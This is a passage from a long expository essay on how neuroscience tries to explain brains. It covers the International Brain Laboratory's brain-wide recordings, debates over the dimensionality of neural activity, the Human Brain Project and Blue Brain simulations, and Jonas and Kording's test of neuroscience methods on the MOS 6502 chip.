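### One decision across the mouse brain

Laboratories use different tasks and methods, and larger recordings don't solve that problem. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of experimenters and theorists, was set up to avoid it. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) describes the group's plan to train mice on one standard task, record across the whole brain, and use theory and analysis to uncover the computations behind decisions.

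Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) reported the recordings, made while mice did a visual task, in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. A pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring it to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of water if it turns the wheel the correct way, and a burst of noise and a short wait if it doesn't. The pattern is sometimes faint or invisible, but for dozens of trials in a row it appears on the same side 80% of the time, so a mouse that has learned which side is more likely can guess better than chance. The mice were correct on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those with an invisible pattern.

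Twelve laboratories inserted probes 699 times in 139 mice and recorded from 279 brain areas. After strict quality checks, they had 75,708 well-isolated neurons. Reports of the project often give the number of neurons as 621,733, but many of these units combine spikes from several cells.

Meshulam and colleagues tested in several ways how widespread each signal was. In one test, they used a program to work out what had happened on a trial from the activity in one area. This can mislead, because a mouse that sees the pattern on the left usually also chooses left. They therefore also compared trials that differed in only one respect, such as the mouse's choice. In this stricter test, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right patterns in the first 100 milliseconds after one appeared. About 4% distinguished left from right choices in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved.

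Signals about reward and movement were much more widespread. The program could use activity in almost any area to detect whether the mouse had just received a reward, and could estimate the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 areas in the main analysis. Much of the reward signal may reflect licking, since activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second while the mice drank.

Choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in many parts of the cortex, where researchers had done much of their earlier work on decisions. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce this behaviour, but the recordings alone can't fully establish that. A few areas could make the decision and send copies of the result elsewhere, and a program may be able to decode a choice from an area that the brain doesn't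 use to choose. The recordings do show that researchers can't find the areas responsible for a decision just by looking for neurons with decision signals.

The task also left most neural activity unexplained. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that some of this unexplained activity might come from movements unrelated to the task.

### Facial movements in the visual cortex

That suggestion already had good evidence behind it. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were in the dark or facing a blank screen. The neurons were still active. Meanwhile, a camera filmed the mice as they sniffed, moved their whiskers and ran.

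To separate shared signals from noise, Stringer and colleagues divided the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns of activity that appeared in both. They then tried to predict these patterns from the video. Sixteen measures of facial movement predicted 21% of all the variation in activity, or 31% of the part that was reliably shared. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movement alone predicted only about half as much. Probes in many areas of the forebrain and midbrain of other mice gave similar results, so the effect was not limited to vision.

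Researchers had often treated this variation as noise and averaged it away. When the mice saw images, movement signals continued, often in the same neurons that responded to the images. But the two kinds of signal overlapped along only one dimension of population activity. To see how such signals can stay separate, suppose an image raises the activity of two neurons equally, while a movement raises the activity of one and lowers that of the other by the same amount. The sum of their activity then depends only on the image and the difference only on the movement, although the effects of image and movement can't be separated using either neuron alone.

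### How researchers reduce many neurons to a few dimensions

Describing the activity of 1,000 neurons may take far fewer than 1,000 numbers if the neurons' activity is related. If one neuron always fires at twice the rate of another, for example, a single number describes both. Dimensionality reduction is a set of methods for finding these shorter descriptions.

The most common method is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in the space of activity along which the recorded points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first ten of these directions, or components, account for nearly all the variation, researchers can describe the activity with ten numbers instead of 1,000.

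The participation ratio summarizes how many components matter. If the variances along the components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λₙ, the ratio is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If four components each have a variance of 5, the participation ratio is 20²/100 = 4, because all four contribute equally. If the variances are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 20, but the ratio is 20²/292, or about 1.4, because one component accounts for most of the variance.

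From the early 2000s, researchers found that a few components could account for most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons. *Dimensionality* (Perich, 2026) mentions examples ranging from the locust's sense of smell to the monkey's premotor cortex. These findings suggested that large populations of neurons might follow fairly simple rules.

### Why simple tasks produce simple data

But the simplicity might come from the experiments. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) gives the example of a monkey reaching in different directions. Once experimenters average the neural activity over many similar reaches, only the direction of the reach and the time since it began still vary. The activity changes smoothly with both, so similar directions and times produce similar patterns.

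Suppose the pattern of neural activity becomes clearly different only when the reach direction changes by 90° or 150 milliseconds pass. A full circle then has four distinct directions, and a 600-millisecond reach has four distinct moments. The experiment can produce only about 4 × 4 = 16 distinct patterns, whether the researchers record 100 neurons or 100,000. Gao and Ganguli call this number the neuronal task complexity. They proved that the dimensionality of the averaged activity cannot exceed this number, and found that it explained the low dimensionality of recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions.

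Gao and Ganguli also showed that researchers may need to record surprisingly few neurons to see how population activity unfolds. If the activity is spread across the population randomly enough, the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. A task with 256 distinct patterns would need only twice as many neurons as one with 16, since log 256 = 2 log 16. They therefore recommend using more complex tasks, rather than just recording more neurons.

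In a complex task, however, the same situation may rarely occur twice, so researchers can't average over repetitions. They then need enough data to make up for the noise. Gao and Ganguli find that M neurons and P trials are roughly enough to recover activity with K dimensions if M and P are both larger than K and

S × √(MP) > K

where S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If K is 20 and S is 0.1, for example, MP must be more than 40,000. Researchers could achieve this with slightly more than 100 neurons and 400 trials, or 400 neurons and 100 trials. More neurons can therefore make up for a shortage of trials, even if they don't reveal more dimensions.

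The number of dimensions found in responses to images also depends on how varied the experiment is. Stringer and colleagues' *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) describes recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mice looking at images. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the responses had about 30 dimensions when the mice saw 32 images and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800. The average responses to 32 images cannot have more than 32 dimensions, so the smaller experiment could not have shown the complexity found in the larger one.

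### Was low dimensionality an artefact?

Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory imaged the million neurons, argues in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier studies found few dimensions because they recorded too few neurons. Manley and colleagues found that half the variation in those million neurons lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour. The rest lay in dimensions with no immediate link to behaviour, and the more neurons they included, the more of these dimensions they found. This is consistent with Gao and Ganguli's limit, which applies to activity averaged over repetitions of a task, because averaging removes activity unrelated to the task.

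Perich defends the earlier findings, arguing that activity can have many dimensions in one sense and few in another. For example, 100 neurons might each fire only when an animal faces within that neuron's own 3.6° range of directions. Principal component analysis would need 99 equally important components to describe their activity, but one number, the animal's heading, determines all of it. Methods that can fit curved shapes may find this simpler description.

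Perich's main example is grid cells in rats. Principal component analysis reduced the activity of more than 100 cells to about six dimensions. A method suited to curved shapes then showed that the activity lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two numbers specify any position. Theorists had predicted this shape. It makes sense because each cell's firing pattern repeats across the floor, so the population activity returns to where it started when the rat walks far enough in certain directions.

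Researchers also disagree about whether dimensionality keeps growing as they record more neurons. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the participation ratio in the mouse visual cortex levels off by a few thousand neurons. They extrapolated from recordings of a few hundred neurons and checked the method on recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in another part of the cortex.

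Their explanation is that many weak correlations together constrain a large population. If every neuron has the same variance and the correlations between pairs average zero but typically have a size of 0.1, their formula for the participation ratio of N neurons becomes

D = N / (1 + 0.01(N − 1))

This gives about 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000, and never more than 100, however many neurons researchers record. Dahmen and colleagues argue that strong connections among neurons in the same circuit produce the correlations.

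The disagreement may come partly from using different measures of dimensionality. Adding 100 components with a variance of 0.01 each to the four components with a variance of 5 would increase the number of dimensions from 4 to 104, but the participation ratio only from 4 to 4.4. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* also derives an upper limit and discusses differences in method that could explain why Manley and colleagues did not find one.

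### Have large recordings produced principles?

Large recordings have suggested some general principles, but the measurements behind them have been hard to determine precisely. In the image experiments, Stringer and colleagues found that the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the second component had half the variance of the first and the third had one third. They proposed that this pattern lets neurons carry a lot of information while still responding similarly to similar images.

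Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, reanalysed the data with a method designed to handle noise better. They found two rates of decline instead of one, which undermines the original rule. According to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, the variance was proportional to about 1/n^0.5 for the first ten components and about 1/n^1.2 for the rest. The responses therefore had substantially fewer important dimensions than the original analysis suggested, which favours a simpler account. Models of the visual cortex also predicted these main components at least 25% better than they predicted single neurons.

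A correction for activity in the dark went the other way. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, found that earlier methods had overestimated how quickly the variance declines. They estimated the exponent for the cortex at 0.7 to 0.85, down from 1 to 1.2. The difference matters because, in a population of 10,000 neurons, half the variance would lie in about 1,500 dimensions if the exponent were 2/3, but in only three if it were 4/3.

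Pachitariu and colleagues also offer a theory of why the variance declines in this way. In their model, neurons influence one another at random, but each pair has equal influence in both directions. The connections are just weak enough that no pattern of activity can sustain itself indefinitely. In a simplified version, if a pattern keeps a fraction g of its activity from one moment to the next and receives steady random input, its variance is proportional to

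1 / (1 − g²)

This is about 1.3 when g is 0.5 and about 50 when g is 0.99, so the patterns that last longest also vary most. The full theory predicts an exponent of about 2/3, close to the measurements from the cortex. It also correctly predicts that components with more variance change more slowly. The theory didn't fit one part of the hippocampus, where the exponent was only 0.4 to 0.5.

This comes close to a theory in the strict sense, since a few assumptions account for several separate observations. It also meets a standard that Gao and Ganguli borrow from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that scientists understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. But a theory based on random connections explains the overall statistics of activity, not how a mouse decides which way to turn a wheel. The brain-wide map has not explained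 that either. Meshulam and colleagues could not determine whether the many areas with choice signals contribute differently to the decision.

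## Did simulating the brain in detail explain it? The Human Brain Project

Researchers can try to combine everything known about the brain's parts in one detailed computer simulation, instead of mapping or recording more of the brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram hoped that a simulation with realistic enough parts would behave like a brain, so that researchers could experiment on it to learn how the brain works. He founded the Human Brain Project to try this on the largest scale, and the European Union funded it from 2013 to 2023.

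### From Blue Brain to a European flagship

Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), in partnership with IBM. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) describes its original aim as simulating a column of rat cortex with about 100,000 neurons. In 2009, Markram began publicizing a plan to build a whole brain in a supercomputer. In 2010, the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year "flagship" projects worth about €1 billion each. In January 2013, it chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene.

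Markram said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Many neuroscientists doubted this claim. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, suspects the project needed a "ridiculously ambitious goal" to get funded at all.

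Frégnac and Laurent explain that the Commission planned to give the project's core team about €430 million of the promised €1 billion. Scientists across Europe were to raise most of the rest from national and regional funders, and the project's management would then decide whether to accept them as partners. In the end, the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

### The open letter and the change of leadership

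In 2014, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee revised the plan for the Human Brain Project's second phase. They cut the programme in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, and 18 laboratories left the project. They also ended research on monkeys and limited most of the remaining experiments to human brain scans and atlases.

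More than 150 neuroscientists protested that July in *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They argued that the project had been too narrow from the start and was becoming narrower, so it might well fail to meet its goals. They also criticized its management as inflexible and closed to outsiders. They asked for a transparent review and, if the Commission could not provide one, for the money to go to grants for individual researchers. If the Commission refused, they would not apply for the partnering projects that were supposed to bring in half the budget.

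Zachary Mainen, who helped organize the letter, described the project as an information technology effort without a realistic plan for understanding brain function (Scientific American, *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*). The project's members replied that the letter divided the field, and they invited the signatories to talks (New Electronics, *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*). Markram later said that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite under a single vision.

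The project's board then started a mediation process under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, according to slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders. Theil (2015), in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, reports that the letter gathered more than 800 signatures and that all but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee agreed with the critics almost point by point. The committee concluded that the project had lost scientific credibility by raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. It also recommended breaking the planned simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

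In February 2015, shortly before the mediators published their report, the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger group. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and planned to make every team, including Markram's, reapply for funding every two years. Its main aim became building shared tools and databases for brain research. It opened six computing platforms in 2016 and later combined them into an online service called EBRAINS. The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

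### Rebuilding a piece of rat cortex

The clearest example of what Markram had in mind came from Blue Brain. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch in two-week-old rats, containing about 31,000 neurons.

Nobody had mapped the connections in this tissue, so the team had to estimate them. They recorded neurons in slices of rat brain and made digital models of the shapes of 1,009 of them. They sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and position, or 207 types when they also considered electrical behaviour. A program then filled a virtual block of tissue with slightly varied copies of the cells, at the densities found in real cortex.

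The branches of these virtual cells came close enough to form a synapse in about 638 million places, far more than the number of synapses real tissue has. The program removed most of these contacts using statistical rules based on connections that experimenters had measured, which left about 37 million synapses. The 55 cell types could form 3,025 kinds of connection (55 × 55), many of which nobody had studied, and the rules predicted that 1,941 of them would occur. The result was a typical wiring pattern, unlike the MICrONS map of mouse cortex, which shows the actual synapses of one animal.

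Combining so many measurements also helped the team find mistakes in them. Earlier studies had reported 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses. The researchers counted again and found about 109,000.

The simulation reproduced the results of several experiments that the team had not used to build it. Researchers usually keep slices of brain tissue in fluid that contains more calcium than the fluid in a living brain. The simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts at this higher calcium level, but irregularly and mostly independently when the level was lower. The activity of real slices changed in the same way when the team lowered the calcium around them.

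The team also imitated the flick of a rat's whisker by activating 60 incoming fibres. Most of the simulated responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first, much as in living rats. But fewer neurons reduced their firing in the simulation than in the real experiment.

Markram and colleagues did not adjust the model to fit these results from living animals, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they ran the comparisons near the calcium level at which the network switches between its two kinds of activity. For example, groups of three neurons fired in a precise, repeating order at 1.25 millimolar calcium, as neurons do in living rats, but not at 1.0 millimolar. Experimenters have measured concentrations from 0.9 to 1.3 millimolar in living brains, depending partly on whether the animal is awake, so the match depended on a setting that the data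 did not fix exactly.

The researchers did not design the model to reproduce any particular experiment or all the conditions in a living brain. They left out neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and the changes in synapses that allow animals to learn. The simulated tissue also had no body and no task, so it could not show how a rat uses its sense of touch.

### Why an accurate copy can remain unexplained

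Suppose someone simulated every gear in Marr's cash register. The simulation would give the right totals, and it would be easier to study than the real machine because a person could remove any gear and put it back. But someone who had never heard of addition would still have to come up with the idea to understand what the machine was doing.

Frégnac and Laurent made a similar objection to the Human Brain Project. They accepted that simulations are essential in modern science but argued that simulations alone do not produce understanding. Researchers need to use them to test specific hypotheses, and the project had not formulated any biological ones. A simulation can also match a brain's activity for the wrong reasons. The models of the lobster's stomach circuit, for instance, produced almost the same rhythm with very different synapses and cells.

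The calcium experiment shows how researchers can get from a simulation to an explanation. Markram and colleagues used earlier experiments to set how strongly calcium affects each type of synapse in the model. When the simulated bursts stopped at low calcium, they still had to work out why. They concluded that the bursts probably stopped because low calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. In the model, lowering the concentration from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5.

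A much simpler model helps to explain why the change is so sudden. Suppose that each spike causes an average of k more spikes, each of those causes another k, and so on. After 20 rounds, the number of new spikes per original spike is

k²⁰

This is about 6.7 if k is 1.1 and 0.12 if k is 0.9. A small shift in the balance between excitation and inhibition can therefore determine whether activity spreads through the tissue or dies out.

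This calculation uses none of the 55 cell types, and theorists had already studied the balance between excitation and inhibition in simple networks in the 1990s. The detailed simulation was still useful because it connected that balance to a particular chemical. Researchers studying how a drug affects the cortex might need the same kind of detail. But the explanation came from working out which few details mattered, and a more detailed simulation has more details to search through to find them.

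More detail does not always lead to better predictions either. The fly brain simulation described earlier used much simpler neurons, but it had the fly's actual wiring, and its makers knew which behaviour to look for.

### What the project delivered

The Human Brain Project's most widely useful results were maps of the brain, rather than simulations of individual neurons. Its researchers made three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and combined them in an atlas that accounts for differences between people. They also found six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. They linked the atlas to data on gene activity, which let them study how changes in genes associated with depression relate to changes in brain structure.

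One group used brain scans to build models of individual epilepsy patients' brains and estimate where their seizures begin, which could help surgeons decide what tissue to remove. In 2019 the researchers began a clinical trial, EPINOV, which recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether using the models improves the results of surgery. The models describe the activity of a whole brain region with a few equations, so this work drew little on the plan to simulate every cell.

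The project also developed neuromorphic computers, whose design is based partly on how neurons communicate. Its two main machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, became available to outside researchers.

Five experts reviewed the project very favourably for the Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). They credit it with more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. They also count more than 1,000 datasets and about 8,500 returning users on EBRAINS, and report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. They conclude that it contributed significantly to understanding the brain and changed how researchers study it.

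Several neuroscientists had judged the project much more harshly a year earlier. Yves Frégnac, a member and critic of the project, told Nature, "I don’t see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left the project after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. David Hansel, who was never a member, said the project lacked a list of reasonable questions to answer. Even Viktor Jirsa, a leader of the epilepsy research and a member of the project's board, said the project's robotics work still had no connection to its clinical work.

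These verdicts differ largely because the experts and the critics judged the project by different goals. Pipa and colleagues say its objective was to build digital infrastructure for brain research, and by that standard it did well. But Markram had promised a simulated human brain, and many neuroscientists had joined hoping to learn how the brain works. The achievements the experts highlight are mostly tools, data and applications, and do not include a new general theory.

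### Was the management or the idea at fault?

Some of the project's problems came from how the Commission set it up. Frégnac and Laurent note that the Commission gave nearly all the power over a huge public project to one university and three investigators, two of whom worked there. The graphene project, which came out of the same competition, had all its subproject leaders on its executive board and caused little controversy. Andreas Herz, a member of the mediation committee, told Theil that the real problem was how the EU made decisions. Theil contrasts this with the American BRAIN Initiative, whose organizers let scientists shape the plan in public workshops and had many teams compete for grants.

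Better management might have kept the 18 laboratories and brought the project's separate parts together sooner, but it would not have supplied the missing data or hypotheses. The human brain has roughly three million times as many neurons as the piece of rat cortex, and researchers know much less about how its cells connect. According to Theil, some critics of the simulation still supported the project's work on data and computing tools.

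Blue Brain is a better test of Markram's idea than the Human Brain Project, which gave up early on simulating the whole brain. Markram directed Blue Brain for nearly 20 years with money from the Swiss government, and it continued until the end of 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* reports that the team published around 300 papers and wrote more than 18 million lines of code. By the end, the team had developed methods for growing virtual neurons, predicting their connections and simulating an entire mouse brain.

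The team considered its mission accomplished, but all nine achievements EPFL lists are methods for building or running models, and none explains what a brain circuit computes. The models are also less complete than "an entire mouse brain" might suggest. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says that they represent an average mouse and include only simplified versions of the less well-known areas. Future researchers might use these models to develop a theory, but two decades of fairly stable work on detailed simulation did not produce one.

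### EBRAINS and Blue Brain after the projects ended

An independent non-profit foundation took over Blue Brain's work in 2025 and offers virtual laboratories where researchers can build and run their own simulations. EBRAINS won a grant of about €38 million for 2024 to 2026, after the Commission turned down an earlier application.

In 2026, the leaders of EBRAINS asked neuroscientists around the world what it should do next. They received 139 proposals and discussed them at a two-day meeting, according to The Scientist's *EBRAINS Crowdsources the Future of European Neuroscience*. Participants split about evenly over whether to put medical uses ahead of basic research. Some users wanted more practical improvements, and one said that moving between the platform's simulations of molecules and of whole brains still took a lot of work. The leaders planned to apply for another €32 million that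 June.

EBRAINS has no single scientific goal like Markram's, but its funders have begun to favour a different kind of model. In its 2026 call for proposals to run the service, CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*, the EU asks applicants to develop foundation models for neuroscience. These models do not have to reproduce the brain cell by cell.

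## Would the standard methods work on complete data? The microprocessor test

Wiring diagrams, recordings and simulations of the brain all leave a lot out, so when they fail to explain a circuit, missing data could be the reason. Jonas and Kording ruled out that reason by applying neuroscience's methods to an old computer chip. They had its full wiring diagram, could record every transistor at every moment, and knew how it worked.

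### The biologist and the radio

The idea comes from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio made of about 100 components.

The biologists sort the components by shape and colour. Then they collect many identical radios, remove one component from each and see which radios stop playing. One researcher finds that a long extendable object is essential and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

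An engineer would probably guess that both objects are antennas for different wavebands. The biologists' results are all correct, but knowing that a part is necessary doesn't tell them what it does. They could replace a visibly burnt component, but not repair a radio whose adjustable components are badly set, because the fault wouldn't show in how those components look or how they are connected.

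Lazebnik thought the difference lay in language. Engineers use standard circuit diagrams that include the value of each component, so they can calculate what a circuit will do. Biologists draw arrows between proteins, and these diagrams rarely allow a clear prediction. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) replaces the radio with a computer and the biologists with neuroscientists. Jonas and Kording actually carried out an experiment of this kind.

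### The chip and its known answer

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one determines whether current can flow between the other two.

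Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of play.

They used "understanding" to mean the account that students of computer engineering learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores of eight bits each. The decoder then turns on the arithmetic unit, which contains adders. The adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

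A one-bit adder, for example, handles one column of a binary sum. It takes a digit from each number, A and B, and the carry C from the column to the right. Its two outputs are

sum = 1 if an odd number of A, B and C are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of A, B and C are 1, otherwise 0

Eight one-bit adders in a row can add any two eight-bit numbers. Someone who knows this can predict a sum the chip has never calculated, and could build another adder from different parts. Jonas and Kording asked whether each of neuroscience's methods would lead a researcher towards this kind of explanation.

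### Sorting transistors by their wiring

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had already analysed the wiring around three of the registers. Their algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their positions and connections. One type stored bits in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another type controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

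Jonas and Kording presented this result as a success in the earlier paper because computer architects would recognize the types. In the later paper, they called it "superficially impressive". The transistors are all of one physical kind and differ only in their place in the circuit, but a neuroscientist who saw the result might conclude that the chip contains several kinds of transistor, as a brain contains several kinds of neuron. The types do reflect real differences in what the transistors do, though Jonas and Kording needed the chip's original schematics to say what each type was for.

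### The Donkey Kong transistor

Next, they damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first picture.

| Games lost | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

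The chip went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong existed, so none of its transistors could be there for that game. A researcher who called a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because its loss stops only Donkey Kong would therefore be wrong about its purpose.

A hypothetical fault in an adder shows how damage to a general-purpose part can stop only one game. Suppose the damage makes the adder lose the carry from the 8s column to the 16s column. The sum 9 + 4 still comes out as 13, because it needs no such carry:

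01001 + 00100 = 01101

But 9 + 8 should be 10001, or 17, and the damaged adder gives 00001, or 1. If Donkey Kong computes a sum like this before it draws its first picture and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor helps carry a 1 in any program that adds numbers. Space Invaders might need the same carry a second later, and a fourth game might need it immediately. Whether a transistor appears specific to one game therefore depends on which games the researcher tests and for how long.

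In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that a researcher might conclude such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version, they changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what the experiment measures. Among these three games, the transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong, but that does not show what it does.

The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect may still be useful. Some may serve instructions that none of the games uses before showing its first picture. Others may already be on whenever they matter, so forcing them on would change nothing.

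### Tuning and correlations

To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. They compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel that Space Invaders had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some responded most at one brightness and less on either side, much as a visual neuron responds most to a line at one angle.

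Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they plotted was directly involved in setting brightness. Without that knowledge, a researcher might have concluded that these transistors represent it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If the chip runs one part of the program while the screen is mostly dark and another while it is bright, any transistor that is busier in one part will seem tuned to brightness.

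They also looked for correlated spiking among 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent did badly at predicting how many would spike at the same time.

Weak correlations can have this effect because there are so many pairs. If 64 transistors have the same spike rate and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number that spike together is larger than it would be for independent transistors by a factor of

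1 + 63ρ

With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about four times as large. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlations in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. The chip's parts interact very simply and still produce similar statistics, so the pattern is little help in identifying the interactions behind it.

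### Rhythms and Granger causality

Brain scans and large electrodes pick up the combined activity of many cells. To imitate these recordings, Jonas and Kording averaged the transistors' activity within several areas of the chip. The averages looked rather like brain signals. Different areas had their own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency roughly according to a power law. Some neuroscientists think that brain areas use rhythms to communicate, and others take the power law as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between two kinds of activity. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of repeated computations, and there is little reason to think the chip is near a tipping point.

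Jonas and Kording used the same averages to test Granger causality, a popular method for inferring which areas influence which. It compares two predictions of an area's activity y at time t. The first uses only the area's own past, in this case the previous 20 measurements:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + a₂₀y(t−20) + error

The second adds the past of another area, x:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + a₂₀y(t−20) + b₁x(t−1) + … + b₂₀x(t−20) + error

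If the second prediction is clearly better, x is said to "Granger-cause" y. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounted for the other recorded areas.

The method correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But during Donkey Kong it also indicated an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the chip's design, a researcher could not have told the correct results from the mistakes.

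Kording said in a Reddit Q&A (*PLOS Science Wednesday*, 2017) that statisticians know such methods do not establish causes. But every experimentalist Kording had discussed them with wanted to interpret the results causally.

### Recording the whole chip

The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the transistors' activity during Space Invaders to six components. This method approximates each transistor's activity as a sum of a few shared patterns with no negative values. They chose six components because that made the results easiest to interpret.

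They then compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they knew. Two components closely followed the two phases of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. A researcher would have been right to conclude that the population activity contains these signals, but knowing that the chip has a clock and uses memory does not explain how it adds or decodes an instruction. Someone without the list of 25 signals would also have had to work out what the components represented.

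### Is a chip too different from a brain?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too readily from chips to brains, and they acknowledge several differences between the two. Brains evolved, while engineers designed the chip. Brains have no single clock like the one that keeps the chip's parts in step. They can often compensate for damage, whereas damage to any one of 1,560 transistors in the chip stops all three games. Brains also process far more in parallel, and a typical neuron has thousands of inputs.

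But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and the simulation contains no noise. Jonas added on Reddit that the brain's ability to recover from damage makes lesions harder to interpret in animals than in the chip. This reply is convincing for lesions but less so for methods that rely on averaging, which may suit a brain with many similar cells better than a chip in which a single switch can matter a great deal.

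*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (2017), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, makes a different objection. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and the games are software running on it. To find out what its transistors do, researchers should have tested whether the damaged chip could still add, compare or store numbers. Damage to a particular part of the brain often removes a specific ability, which suggests that the brain's abilities depend more directly on its physical structure than the games do on the chip's. According to the post, Jonas replied that nobody can be sure the brain has no comparable layer of software.

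One reader of the post added that if the chip were simulating a neural network, damage to one transistor could affect every simulated neuron. The equivalent experiment in an animal might be to remove a gene from all its neurons rather than to destroy one cell.

Jonas and Kording partly accept the point about software. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but add that neuroscientists usually can't make a brain do only one thing. The objection weakens the comparison between a Donkey Kong transistor and a brain area that seems specialized for faces or speech. It doesn't explain the misleading results from tuning and Granger causality, which had other causes.

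### Would better experiments have worked?

Jonas said that one critic thought the paper showed only that its authors were bad experimentalists. Others agreed with its criticism of most of the methods but thought it was unfair to the one they used.

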